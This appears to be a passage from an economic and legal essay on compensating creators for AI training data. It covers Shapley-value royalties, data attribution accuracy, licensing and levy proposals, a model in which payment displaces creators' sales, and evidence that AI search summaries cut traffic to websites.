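Large collections of books do matter. An internal Meta document disclosed in court filings describes tests that replaced some of Llama's training data with pirated books. The model's scores rose notably, even when the added books were all fiction. *Stacked from One* (2026) reports that models given further training without Books3 predicted text less well than models that had it. The judge in *Kadrey* wrote that books "make for especially valuable training data", as the Authors Guild notes. Meta could therefore argue truthfully that no single book was worth anything to it, even while its staff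 were urgently looking for more books.

Obscure books may be worth more to a model than famous ones. Matthew Sag's *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* discusses a study in which Jia and Nagaraj hid a name in short passages from 12,916 books and asked models to supply it. They estimated gains of about 21–23% for GPT models, with stronger effects for less popular titles. Sag questions the reported gains, and recalling characters' names is a narrow skill. But the pattern makes sense, since a model can learn who Elizabeth Bennet is from thousands of web pages, while less popular books have fewer substitutes online.

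### Dividing what several works produce together

If each book is worth nothing and all of them together are worth a lot, the leave-one-out score can't be a sensible way to divide the money. The usual alternative is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. It divides a joint gain by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which contributors could join:

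φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the share that goes to work i, and n is the number of works.
- S is any group of works that leaves out i. The sign Σ means adding up the results for every such group, including the empty one.
- |S| is the number of works in S.
- v(S) is the value of a model trained only on S, and S ∪ {i} is the same group with i added. The second bracket is therefore what i contributes to that group.
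- An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every whole number below it, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. By convention, 0! is 1.
- The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the works in S come before i.

Suppose that articles A and B report the same facts, and a model is worth 10 with either or both of them. Article C adds 4 that nothing else supplies, so a model with all three is worth 14. The calculation for A is:

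| Articles already there | Fraction of orders | What A adds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 10 | 3.33 |
| B | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1/6 | 10 | 1.67 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The products sum to 5, which is A's share. B also gets 5 because it is interchangeable with A, and C gets 4 because it raises the value by 4 regardless of when it is added. The shares add up to 14, the full value of the model. Removing one article at a time instead gives 0 for A, 0 for B and 4 for C, which leaves 10 of the 14 unassigned.

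But the Shapley value is a rule for sharing money fairly, not a forecast of what anyone will pay. If A's owner asks for 3, B's owner can offer the same facts for 2. Another copy costs almost nothing to supply, so the two can undercut each other until the price reaches 0. C's owner has no rival and can charge up to 4. In a competitive market, prices follow the leave-one-out scores, because a buyer won't pay more for an article than it would lose by going without it.

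Now suppose the same facts appear in 1,000 articles. The Shapley value of each falls to 0.01, while C's stays at 4. Each of the 1,000 still has a leave-one-out score and a competitive price of 0.

Organising the owners helps little unless all of them join. If all 1,000 sold together, they could ask for up to 10. But if 999 form a union and the last one sells cheaply, the developer gets all the facts from that owner and has no reason to pay the union. The last owner might well be a public health agency or a volunteer who wants no money.

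### A royalty based on Shapley values

In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) use the Shapley value to divide royalties among copyright owners. When a user pays for a picture or a piece of text, they calculate, for each possible group of owners, how likely a model trained on that group's works would have been to produce the same output. The logarithm of that probability is the group's value, v(S). Each owner's share of the royalty is their Shapley value divided by the total for all owners, with negative values counted as zero.

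The developer keeps part of the revenue for its computers and engineers. One way to set this share is to treat the developer as another contributor, without which the works are worth nothing. In the three-article example, the developer would get 8.67 of the 14, C's owner 2, and the owners of A and B 1.67 each.

The scheme gave sensible results in small tests. Wang and colleagues trained image models on paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, and the painter whose style an image resembled got the largest share. They also tested a small language model on five parts of the Pile. For a medical abstract, the collection of medical abstracts scored highest, and the proceedings of the European Parliament scored negative.

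When users asked for a Coca-Cola logo from a model whose paid sources were Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google, the formula gave the four brands roughly equal shares. Wang and colleagues regard this as avoiding a lopsided payout, but it also means the formula divides the full payout among the owners even when none of them contributed much.

The bigger obstacle is the number of models to train. Each group of owners needs its own model, and four owners can form 16 groups, while twenty can form more than a million. Developers can test a sample of the groups instead, but Wang and colleagues still expect the scheme to work best with a few large owners. A very small owner's share would be tiny and mostly noise.

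Owners could also cheat by republishing their work under another name. If A's owner does this, there are three copies of the same facts, each worth 3.33. A's owner then collects 6.67 instead of 5, and B's owner collects only 3.33.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Data attribution methods are meant to estimate how much each training example contributed to an output without training a new model for each example. During training, every passage shifts the model's parameters in some direction. Influence functions, the best-known of these methods, compare that shift with the one that would make a particular answer more likely, usually after correcting for how sensitive the model is to different parameter changes. The passage gets a high score if the two shifts are in similar directions.

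The cost is falling. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several of these methods on a model with 110 billion parameters, using four high-end chips to process about six 512-token passages a second. At that speed, four chips would take about 155 years to process 15 trillion tokens, and 40,000 chips would take just under six days if the work divided perfectly. The largest developers could afford this, though it is expensive.

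Accuracy is a harder problem. Liu and colleagues removed 50 training passages one at a time, retrained GPT-2 each time, and compared each passage's real effect with its estimated effect. The best method's ranking of the passages had a correlation of 0.845 with the true ranking, where 1 would be perfect. But GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, the training set had only 512 passages, and the largest model in these accuracy tests had 7 billion parameters. Checking a leading model this way would require repeating a very expensive training run for every work tested.

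Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether the passages with high scores were relevant to what a model had learned. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and looked for the sentences that taught the models facts such as Paris being the capital of France. On average, at most 35% of the ten sentences that a method ranked as most influential named both the city and the country. Many of the rest mentioned only one, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

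This doesn't necessarily mean the methods failed. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences supporting the facts and trained again, accuracy fell only three or four percentage points, from about 20%. Models seem to pick up a fact partly from scattered mentions and good guesses. A perfectly accurate method might therefore give much of the credit to datelines and little to the reporter who established the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in these methods could lead to "unfair compensation", but even correct scores could seem unfair to authors.

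Paying for works also requires setting amounts, and a method can rank works well while getting the amounts badly wrong. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes a method for images that uses less computation but gives only a ranking. In *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues retrained a music model 22 times, leaving out a different artist's catalogue each time. Two attribution methods ranked the catalogues about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000.

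Zhang and colleagues then asked when a royalty based on such scores would be better than a flat fee. Musicians generally prefer steady income, so a royalty that varies because of measurement errors gives them extra risk with no benefit in return. At most one of the 22 catalogues had scores precise enough to justify a royalty. On this evidence, the large flat fees in existing contracts are a reasonable response to bad measurement.

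Developers would also have a reason to influence the scores. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp et al., 2026) found that training a small model further on authors' books while making it partly forget free ones cut the authors' share of payments by 62.5% under one attribution method and 16.7% under another. The model still wrote in the authors' styles but became much worse at predicting their text, so this approach would probably have a drawback for developers too.

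For now, attribution is more useful for dividing money among a few big collections than for paying individual authors. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) calls crediting whole datasets technically the simplest option. Authors would be named on a public list and paid a share of a licence fee. This requires no measurement, but someone still has to negotiate the fee.

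### The buyer has already read it

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described a basic difficulty with selling information. Buyers can't tell what information is worth without seeing it, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. If a consultant explains an idea in full to win a contract, for example, the client may carry it out without hiring them.

A developer has to train on at least part of an archive to find out what it would add, and by then the developer already has the benefit of that part. Sellers can offer a sample under a contract that allows only evaluation, but they would struggle to prove that a buyer had broken it.

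A developer may have a copy of an open web page before any negotiation starts, so it can learn more about the work's value than the owner knows. Meta could test how pirated books affected Llama because it had the files, while the authors could not run that test. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Meta had earlier tried to license books from publishers but gave up because it was harder than expected.

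Copyright reduces Arrow's problem where it lets an owner show a work and still forbid copying. But it doesn't protect the facts in the work, and *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that AI makes this gap more important. Extracting useful knowledge from documents used to take skilled work, which gave the people who had done it something to sell. If a model can do it in seconds, the price of that knowledge falls toward the cost of making another copy, which is almost nothing.

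Vincent and colleagues want journalists, researchers and artists to bargain together. They also ask governments to confirm that this wouldn't break competition law, since sellers who agree on a price can look like a cartel. Their case that sellers need to organise is strong, but it is less clear how they would deal with owners who are happy to give the same information away.

### Many owners facing one buyer

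Real articles rarely match as exactly as A and B. *Market Design for AI* (Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, 2026), a preliminary draft, studies how partial overlap affects prices. In its model, N creators each produce an imperfect answer to the same question and choose how much effort to put into quality. One AI company then combines their answers into a better one.

The creators don't bid against each other here. The company names a price per unit of quality, and each creator decides how much quality is worth producing at that price. When all the creators overlap equally, the price is:

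p = 1 / (2 × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

The overlap, ρ, is how closely the creators' errors match, from 0 for independent work to nearly 1 for near-copies. With no overlap, the price is 0.5 however many creators there are. With 1,000 creators, it falls to about 0.005 at an overlap of only 0.1, and to about 0.001 at an overlap of 0.5. Creators can lose most of their bargaining power even if none of them undercuts the others, because the company knows it can get most of the same information elsewhere in the group.

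Farboodi and colleagues find that creators produce exactly half the quality that would be best for society, even when they have full property rights and can make deals at no cost. They attribute this to both the overlap between works and the company's market power, but in their formulas the shortfall is the same at any level of overlap, including none. Overlap lowers the price, but it also lowers the level of quality that would be best for society, because many careful accounts of the same event add little to one another. The shortfall comes from having a single buyer that sets the price, and its exact size depends on the assumed shape of creators' costs.

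The comparison is also too harsh on free use. In the model, nobody creates anything when the price is zero, because creators can sell only to the AI company. Newspapers can also sell to readers, and the draft says a later version should let creators sell directly to the public.

In an extension of the model, Farboodi and colleagues find what they call an originality penalty. Highly original creators produce work of about half the ideal quality, while conventional ones reach roughly 79% or more of theirs. Original creators fall further short because society would have wanted much more effort from them, even if the company pays them no less per unit.

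Their tentative remedy is an intermediary that sells on behalf of many creators and does several things a lone seller can't:

- It sets a minimum price, so that the company can't exploit the overlap between members.
- It charges AI companies a high fixed fee for access and a low fee for each additional amount of data, so that training on more material stays cheap.
- It takes a small levy from what each work earns and uses the money for a bonus, which rises with a work's originality and with what it cost to make.

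The bonus is probably the hardest part to run, because the intermediary would need to know how original each work is and what it cost to make, and members would have an incentive to exaggerate both. Farboodi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this information is available. They also worry that a majority of conventional creators would vote to abolish the bonus. Like the 999-member union, the minimum price holds only if the company can't get similar material from nonmembers.

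### Archives that can hold out

An owner whose material has no substitute, by contrast, is in a strong bargaining position. The developer loses 4 without C, so C's owner can refuse every offer below, say, 3.50 and may well get that much. How they split the 4 depends on which side is harmed less by waiting.

If several archives are each essential, any owner who holds out for more can stop the deal. Suppose a medical model is worth 12 with both a collection of scans and the matching diagnoses, and nothing with only one of them. Removing either collection loses the full 12, so each owner can demand nearly all of it, and together they can ask for almost 24. The Shapley value gives them 6 each, but neither owner has to accept that split.

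Training data is rarely this indispensable. A general chatbot would still be useful without Reddit's conversations, though a bit worse. The cost of making a substitute also limits the price. If a developer can hire experts to write something as good as C for 3, C's owner can't get 4. And an archive's owner can hold out for a higher price only on material that the developer hasn't already copied.

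Music may be an exception. Zhang and colleagues argue that no blend of other artists' work can replace a distinctive catalogue, and that losing several such catalogues harms a platform more than the individual losses added together. If every artist gets the same terms, the distinctive ones tend to leave first because they have better options elsewhere. This part of their argument is theoretical, but it fits a market where customers may ask for a particular sound.

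### Which material should keep a price

A legal right to charge wouldn't give every work a positive price. If the law required permission to use two works that could replace each other, their owners could still undercut each other until the price reached zero. Widely reported facts, ordinary product descriptions and introductions to common topics such as photosynthesis should end up close to free, unless their owners sell together and almost none of them break away to sell on their own.

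Exclusive news should command a price for as long as it stays exclusive, which may be only hours for a national scandal. Local reporting can stay exclusive longer if only one reporter attends the council meetings.

Owners of material that was never public have a stronger bargaining position. A developer can't already have a copy of an engineering company's fault records and would have trouble recreating them. Experts who write to order can also keep charging for their work, because they can stop writing if they aren't paid. Owners of large archives of unusual material have a similar advantage if they can keep crawlers out, and so might owners of music catalogues with a recognisable style.

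The small site about moths may have the only good description of a rare species, so its marginal value could be above zero. But if a dozen people a year ask a chatbot about that moth, the description might be worth a few cents, far less than negotiating a contract would cost.

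## Whether the money reaches creators, and what paying them does

The right to charge for a work often belongs to someone other than the person who made it. News Corp owns the articles its reporters write, and Reddit can sell what its users post. Payments for training data usually go first to companies like these. The author's share then depends on a contract they may have signed long before anyone was selling training data.

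### From developer to author

In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) collected 73 publicly known data deals and found signs in only six that sellers shared the money with the people who made the material. Fifteen of the other deals had a public price, totaling $677.3 million. The only public figure for a payment to a creator was $2,500, so they conclude that creators' royalties are close to zero.

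That comparison is too harsh. The $2,500 is what a HarperCollins author gets for one book, not a total. It is half of the $5,000 per title that Microsoft reportedly paid, so author and publisher appear to split the fee evenly. The survey also counts an undisclosed royalty as zero. At least $100 million of the $677.3 million went to Shutterstock, which pays its photographers through a Contributor Fund. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) describes this fund as a percentage of licensing revenue, divided according to how much material each person contributed.

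But the count of six is also too high. Two of the six, Perplexity and ProRata, share revenue with news publishers, which may or may not pass any of it on to journalists. Three others, Adobe, ElevenLabs and Mubert, deal directly with photographers, voice actors and musicians. That leaves HarperCollins as the only traditional publisher in the survey known to have passed on part of its fee.

What arrives therefore varies a great deal:

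- Authors who accepted the HarperCollins offer get about half.
- Reddit's users get nothing from its data licences, though they do get a free forum.
- Academic authors often get nothing extra that anyone can see. The survey lists $75 million in 2024 deals for the publisher Informa, and no revenue sharing.
- Staff reporters normally get their salary and no separate royalty. They benefit if the fee keeps the newsroom open.

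Even a publisher that wants to pay may not know whom to pay. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets, over 70% of which omitted the licence. Without a record of where a dataset's contents came from, a buyer cannot easily pay the authors.

### Five ways to avoid separate bargains

Few individual authors could negotiate with OpenAI even if they owned all their rights. Several proposals would remove the need to negotiate, or at least give authors more bargaining power.

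| Scheme | Who pays | Who sets the rate | How the money is divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective licence | Developers that choose to buy it | A licensing body and the buyer | The body pays its members under its own rules |
| Compulsory licence | Any developer that trains on the works | A public authority | A collecting body pays owners by a formula |
| Levy | Companies that sell AI products | Lawmakers or a public authority | Collecting societies pay creators, or put the money in funds for them |
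| Collective bargaining | Developers that reach an agreement | A group of producers and the developer | The group decides |
| Learnright | Developers that want to train on a work | The owner and the developer | The owner keeps it, subject to any contract with the author |

### Collective licences

Music is the usual model, since a radio station can buy a licence from ASCAP, a body that represents songwriters, without finding each one. Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, call these bodies "uniquely equipped" to help creators earn money from their rights. The Copyright Clearance Center, which sells such licences, published their paper.

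In early 2025, the main licences available for text didn't cover training public chatbots. Stephens describes three in *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*. The Copyright Clearance Center's licence covered AI systems that a company uses internally. An Australian licence let employees put articles into prompts and share the answers with colleagues. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency sold a licence for text and data mining that expressly excluded generative AI.

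Dividing the money among creators is harder for AI training than for music. A radio station can report which songs it played, but a language model doesn't use individual articles in a way anyone can count. Sag argues, partly for this reason, that ASCAP's system for paying songwriters doesn't transfer to language models.

Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, assessed collective licensing in a 2026 paper for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to the summary in *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), large publishers may manage to negotiate licences, but individual authors face such high transaction costs that collective licensing is infeasible "without some intervention". In earlier work cited by Stephens, Samuelson objected that a general model uses every kind of material, so the licence would have to cover billions of creators, many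 of whom nobody can trace. She also expected the licensing bodies to keep most of the money.

Finding the owner of the small site about moths, checking who wrote its pages and sending the money could easily cost more than the site's $17 share of a $10 billion budget. The objection is much weaker for novels or newspapers, whose publishers are known and whose payments would be larger. Stephens takes the obstacles seriously but still expects collective licensing to become normal.

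One possible intervention is extended collective licensing, which lets a licensing body sell rights to the works of people who never joined it. *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning* (Axhamn, 2025) examines this approach. A developer can license nearly everything in one purchase, but the body still has to find the non-members to pay them. Spain's government proposed such a system for AI but withdrew the proposal after many rights holders objected that it would limit their options.

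### Compulsory licences

Under a compulsory licence, a developer can use any covered work without the owner's permission but must pay a set fee. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, compared this with a licensing market, free use, and free use with an opt-out. The compulsory licence was best for society under most of the assumptions Peukert tried. Free use with an opt-out, which is roughly the European Union's current rule, came last because owners withdraw works and nobody funds new ones.

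Peukert wants creators to be paid so that they keep producing new work. He doesn't think owners deserve money for their old work as such. If the pool paid the same for every token, most of the money would go to existing archives, including those of dead authors. His argument therefore seems to require that the pool pay mainly for new writing.

According to Stephens, a paper from the U.S. Copyright Office suggests using a work's revenue as a rough measure of its value. This would be cheap to administer, but it would favour bestsellers, and obscure books may add more to a model than famous ones. A free web page without advertising has no revenue, so its author would get nothing.

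Setting the rate is also difficult because an authority has no market price to copy, and whatever rate it chooses, some owners could have got more by bargaining alone. Letting those owners opt out would remove much of the best material from the licence, but making them stay might force Reddit, for example, to accept less than Google already pays it.

In December 2025, a committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a licence that would let AI developers train on any work they could lawfully access, with no way for owners to opt out. Another government-appointed committee would set royalties as a share of revenue, and a central body would collect them for creators. The proposal was a working paper for public comment and didn't change the law.

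The European Parliament has taken a different position from the study its committee requested. In a resolution of 10 March 2026, it asked the European Commission to make voluntary collective licensing easier, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*. Parliament also wants developers to disclose fully what they train on. If a developer didn't, courts would presume it had infringed copyright unless it proved otherwise. That would help authors who suspect a company of using their books but can't see the training data.

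The resolution isn't binding, and only the Commission can propose the legislation. Wolters Kluwer expected the Commission's review of the 2019 copyright directive no sooner than June 2026, with compulsory licensing possibly on the agenda. Sacem Luxembourg, itself a collective management organisation, presents the vote as support for collective management in *Generative AI & Copyright* (2026).

### Levies on AI products

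A levy can avoid the question of whose work trained which model. Martin Senftleben, a law professor in Amsterdam, has developed the idea in several papers. In *Win-Win* (2025), he proposes removing copyright obstacles to training while making sure authors get paid. Companies whose AI systems can replace human work would pay a levy on those systems, and collecting societies would use the money to support human creators.

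In slides for a November 2025 symposium, Senftleben (2025) calls the levy a basic income. Creators who think they can do better could opt out and sell individual licences, using the levy payment as a benchmark. The levy gives them a fallback in negotiations, but the developer also knows that it needs to offer only slightly more. Senftleben (2026), in *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative*, contrasts the current trend towards individual licences with the possible advantages of collective payment.

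Senftleben wants authors to get paid, but he doesn't rely on the market dilution theory. He thinks competition from AI shouldn't count as damage to a work's normal exploitation when the output takes only ideas or style. Someone can therefore agree with the US Department of Justice about dilution and still support a levy as social policy.

In the Max Planck Society's *How journalism can survive in the age of AI*, Josef Drexl, a director at a Max Planck institute in Munich, argues for also paying creators whose works no developer ever used, because they too face competition from AI. Nobody would then need to prove what was in a training set. For journalism, he proposes a separate levy on citizens, similar to Germany's broadcasting fee. Voters would decide each year which press publishers got the money. To qualify, a publisher would have to meet quality standards and spend a minimum share of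 its costs on paying journalists.

That last condition is a good one, because few other parts of these schemes deal directly with publishers keeping the money. The annual vote seems riskier, because a local paper that covers council meetings for 3,000 readers can't win many votes, however useful it is. heise online's *AI companies should pay a levy to the press and creatives* notes that the idea of a citizens' levy isn't new and that nobody has tried to implement it.

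The general weakness of a levy is that it rewards people for being creators rather than for making work needed to train models. Somebody also has to decide who counts as a creator, which gets harder as more people use AI to write. A levy also leaves owners with no say over how developers use their work.

### Collective bargaining and a learnright

Authors who care about more than money may prefer to bargain as a group. Vincent and colleagues want groups of producers to negotiate how companies may use a model, what they must report and what they pay in future. Members would have to stop developers from getting the same material in other ways.

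Jia and colleagues propose that such groups form around a particular task. For example, a developer building a medical model would test samples from many small collections on an inexpensive model, then make an offer for the combination that helped most. The contributors would divide the money according to what each had added, which would involve all the measurement problems of Shapley values. Jia and colleagues concede that they have no full answer for material with many substitutes.

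A learnright would be a new exclusive right to license AI training. Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, propose adding it to copyright holders' existing rights, so that the right to charge would no longer depend on how judges apply fair use. Malone and Pasquale (2026), in *Copyright Law Wasn’t Built for the AI Era. We Need ‘Learnright.’*, make the case for a wider audience. They have a point that copyright deals badly with machines that learn from an article and then paraphrase it.

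Pasquale and colleagues expect the market to share revenue fairly once a learnright exists. This seems optimistic, since the right would be worth little to owners whose work has close substitutes. The right would go to copyright holders, so if an author has signed everything over to a publisher, the publisher would probably get the new right too, unless the law said otherwise.

### How payment can cost creators their customers

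All these schemes are based on the assumption that creators are better off if they get paid. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) agree, but find that payment can also end creators' sales.

The model has one platform, such as a stock photo site, and two creators, a stronger and a weaker photographer. Customers' tastes are spread evenly along a line with one photographer at each end, and a photographer's pictures are worth less to customers further from her. The site also sells pictures made by an AI trained on both photographers' work, and these match every customer's taste exactly. A photographer who can't cover her costs leaves the site and takes her training data with her.

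Luo and colleagues work through an example in abstract units, which are easier to follow as dollars and 1,000 customers. A picture from the stronger photographer is worth $7 to the customer it suits best, and one from the weaker photographer $4. An AI picture is worth $5.50 to everybody. Each photographer gets 30% of her own sales, and staying on the site costs the weaker one about $52. It then goes like this:

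1. Before AI, the site charges $2.75 for either photographer's pictures. Of the 1,000 customers, 450 buy nothing.
2. The site adds AI pictures at $5.50 and pays nothing for the data. It would like more customers to switch, and it can push them by raising the price of the photographers' pictures. But if the weaker photographer leaves, the AI gets much worse.
3. So the site stops at $3.51. The weaker photographer sells 49 pictures, and 30% of 49 × $3.51 is about $52, just enough to keep her.
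4. Now the law makes the site share 30% of its AI revenue equally between the two. The weaker photographer's half is about $763, so she would stay even if she sold nothing.
5. The site no longer has to protect her sales. It raises the price of the photographers' pictures to $6.25, which is more than hers are worth to anyone, and all her customers buy AI pictures instead.

The formulas give these results:

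| | Before AI | AI, no payment | AI, with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a photographer's picture | $2.75 | $3.51 | $6.25 |
| Price of an AI picture | – | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Weaker photographer's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger photographer's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI pictures sold | – | 602 | 925 |
| Site's profit | $1,059 | $4,289 | $3,889 |
| Weaker photographer's profit | $52 | $0 | $712 |
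| Stronger photographer's profit | $260 | $277 | $814 |
| Customers' surplus | $981 | $621 | $28 |
| Total surplus | $2,352 | $5,187 | $5,443 |

Customers' surplus is what the pictures are worth to them beyond what they pay. It nearly disappears when the photographers are paid, because the site then charges exactly what an AI picture is worth to customers. The photographers together gain $1,249, while customers lose $593 and the site loses $400. The total surplus still rises by about 5%, since more customers get a picture that suits them perfectly.

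Paying for data doesn't make the AI better or cheaper. The photographers lose sales only because the site sets a different price for their pictures when it pays. A site that pays also keeps moving customers to AI pictures as AI improves, whereas one that doesn't pay leaves the photographers' price and sales where they were. With payment, once an AI picture is worth $7, nobody buys from either photographer, though both earn more than ever from their data.

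Whether this is a bad outcome depends on what the payment was meant to achieve. A photographer who mainly wants an income should be pleased, but one who wants people to choose her pictures would have lost that. A campaign to preserve photography as a trade would have backfired.

The site doesn't always lose either. In this example, if the weaker photographer's costs were above about $85 and the other's rose in proportion, protecting her sales would cost the site more than sharing its AI revenue, so it would choose to pay even if no law required it.

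### When the result fails

The result depends heavily on the assumption that photographers can take their data away. Luo and colleagues point out that a site with permanent rights to old pictures has less reason to protect anyone's sales. The argument therefore applies better to new material and to licences that need renewing than to pages that developers have already copied.

The effect of payment depends just as much on the number of creators. Each photographer is essential to the AI if there are only two, but if there are a million, losing one would barely affect the site. It would then have little reason to keep her pictures cheap, even if it paid nothing, so payment wouldn't deprive her of the protection of low prices.

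The assumption of a single platform is also restrictive. It means the photographers can't sell anywhere else, and the site sets the price of both their work and the AI product that competes with it. This describes some stock libraries reasonably well, but it doesn't fit a newspaper that sells its own subscriptions and licenses its archive to OpenAI, because OpenAI can't raise the newspaper's price.

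Luo and colleagues also find that if getting a good AI picture takes a lot of prompting, the site goes back to selling the weaker photographer's work. In their example, this happens once the effort costs each customer about $3.60 a picture. Sharing the AI revenue according to how much each photographer's work improves the AI usually just moves money to the stronger photographer. But if the weaker photographer's pictures add very little, her share may not cover her costs, and she might leave.

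Chaimanowong reaches a much more optimistic conclusion about compensation, using a model in which the creators themselves use AI. Each creator can make a post by hand at a cost, generate one for free with little control over the result, or post nothing. The platform can't tell which posts are machine-made. Without intervention, most creators use AI, which leads to too many posts on some subjects and too few on others, and consumers engage less.

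The platform then shares some of its revenue with certain creators, which makes it worthwhile to produce valuable work by hand. Human-made content, consumer engagement and the platform's profit all rise.

The models reach different conclusions mainly because creators are paid for different things in each. In Luo and colleagues' model, photographers get a share of what AI pictures earn, so the site can replace their sales with AI pictures and still keep their data. Chaimanowong's platform sells no AI pictures of its own and makes money when people like what creators post, so it has a reason to pay for posts its audience would otherwise miss. A policy meant to keep people creating would do better to pay for new work that an audience wants, as Chaimanowong's platform does. A share of AI revenue is a better way to compensate people who have already lost their customers.

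Luo and colleagues also leave open whether their photographers would keep taking new pictures once nobody bought their work. Peukert's case for compulsory payment depends on the answer. He expects users to bear most of the cost of royalties, so they gain only if the royalties lead to enough new work to improve AI products.

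## What AI has done to the supply of online content

Peukert's case for compulsory payment assumes that people publish less when AI companies use their work for free. There is some evidence on whether they do, but people who cite it often confuse three ways in which AI can change the supply of content:

- Readers get answers elsewhere. When a chatbot or an AI summary answers a question, the site that would have answered it loses a visit, and perhaps a subscriber or a future volunteer.
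- Creators object to training. A photographer who doesn't want a model to learn from her pictures may stop uploading them, even if as many people look at them as before.
- Content gets cheaper to make. Anyone can now produce a passable article in seconds, which adds to the total but may crowd out human work.

Only the objection to training is directly about training data. A site can lose readers to a chatbot that never trained on its pages, because the chatbot learned the same facts elsewhere. Payments for training data would therefore make up for lost readers only if the money went to the sites that lost them and replaced the income from those visits. Payments would do even less about cheap content, since models that can write it already exist.

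### Answers that replace visits

The best evidence on lost visits comes from a randomised experiment. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 American Chrome users to use a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For one group, the extension removed Google's AI summaries before the user could see them and moved the links up to fill the gap. A control group saw Google as usual.

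Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summary clicked on 0.38 unpaid links per search, compared with 0.61 among people who had it hidden. The summaries cut clicks on those searches by about 38%, or roughly ten visits per hundred searches of any kind. Clicks on adverts and the number of searches barely changed. When Google produced no summary, the two groups clicked equally often, so the extension itself probably didn't change how people behaved. In a revised abstract from July, Agarwal (2026) puts the loss at 39.8%.

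Google has said that its summaries send sites better visitors, even if they send fewer. In a later article about the experiment, Agarwal and Sen report no difference in how long visitors stayed on a site or how often they left immediately. Links inside the summaries accounted for only about 8% of all clicks.

People whose summaries had been hidden were also just as satisfied with their searches. That is weaker evidence than the clicks, because most of them didn't realise anything was missing and so had nothing to compare. The experiment covered only desktop users who take paid surveys, and it can't show whether any site that lost visits went on to publish less.

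*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studies how Google's AI summaries affected traffic to Wikipedia. Google launched the summaries in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until 2025, so the paper compares about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions, from December 2023 to December 2024.

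After the launch, the average English article's monthly visits from search engines fell from 4,222 to 3,559, or 15.7%. Visits to the German versions also fell, from 624 to 557, or 10.8%, although few of their readers saw the summaries. The ratio of English to German visits fell by about 5.5%, which is the part of the English loss that the German trend doesn't explain. The same comparison with the French versions gives 4.8%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month.

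This figure is much smaller than the 38% in the experiment, partly because it averages over many readers who never saw a summary. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google showed summaries for only some searches there.

The estimate also depends on which articles are used for comparison. English articles lost 16.5% when compared with Japanese ones over a shorter period. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) cites about 15% for Wikipedia articles exposed to the summaries. The 5% estimate seems better supported, because German and French readers are probably more like American readers than Japanese readers are, and the German and French comparisons give similar results. But it assumes that the language editions would otherwise have moved roughly in step. If they would have diverged after the launch anyway, by half as much as their largest divergence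 before it, the study could not rule out zero effect.

In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen 8% from all causes combined, a figure Vincent and Pham cite in an essay on AI and online communities. The Foundation found the decline only after improving its bot detection. Crawlers that look like people can hide a fall in readership, so sites with less careful counts than Wikipedia's may have lost more readers than they think.

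News publishers report much larger losses. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff. Vox Media blamed the "decimation of search traffic" when it began selling parts of its business in May 2026. As many as 68% of American Google searches from January to April 2026 ended without a visit to a public website.

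These figures have no comparison group. Business Insider's count begins seven months before ChatGPT existed, and a large share of searches ended without a click long before AI summaries appeared.

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) gives a better idea of the timing by tracking visits to 30 large news sites, including CNN, *The New York Times* and the BBC. Between ChatGPT's release and May 2024, direct visits fell moderately, while visits from search held steady. Both have fallen since Google launched its summaries. But Google also changed how it ranks pages in August 2024, and this comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

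### From fewer visits to fewer contributions

A fall in visits doesn't necessarily reduce the supply of content right away. A newspaper whose readership drops from a million to 800,000 can still publish as many articles, at least until it runs out of money.

Visiting and contributing are much more closely linked on a question-and-answer site, because the person who arrives with an unsolved problem is also the person who writes the question. New questions on Stack Overflow fell by about 78% in the year to late 2025, according to figures that Vincent and Pham cite. Activity there was already declining before ChatGPT, so that number alone doesn't measure the effect of AI.

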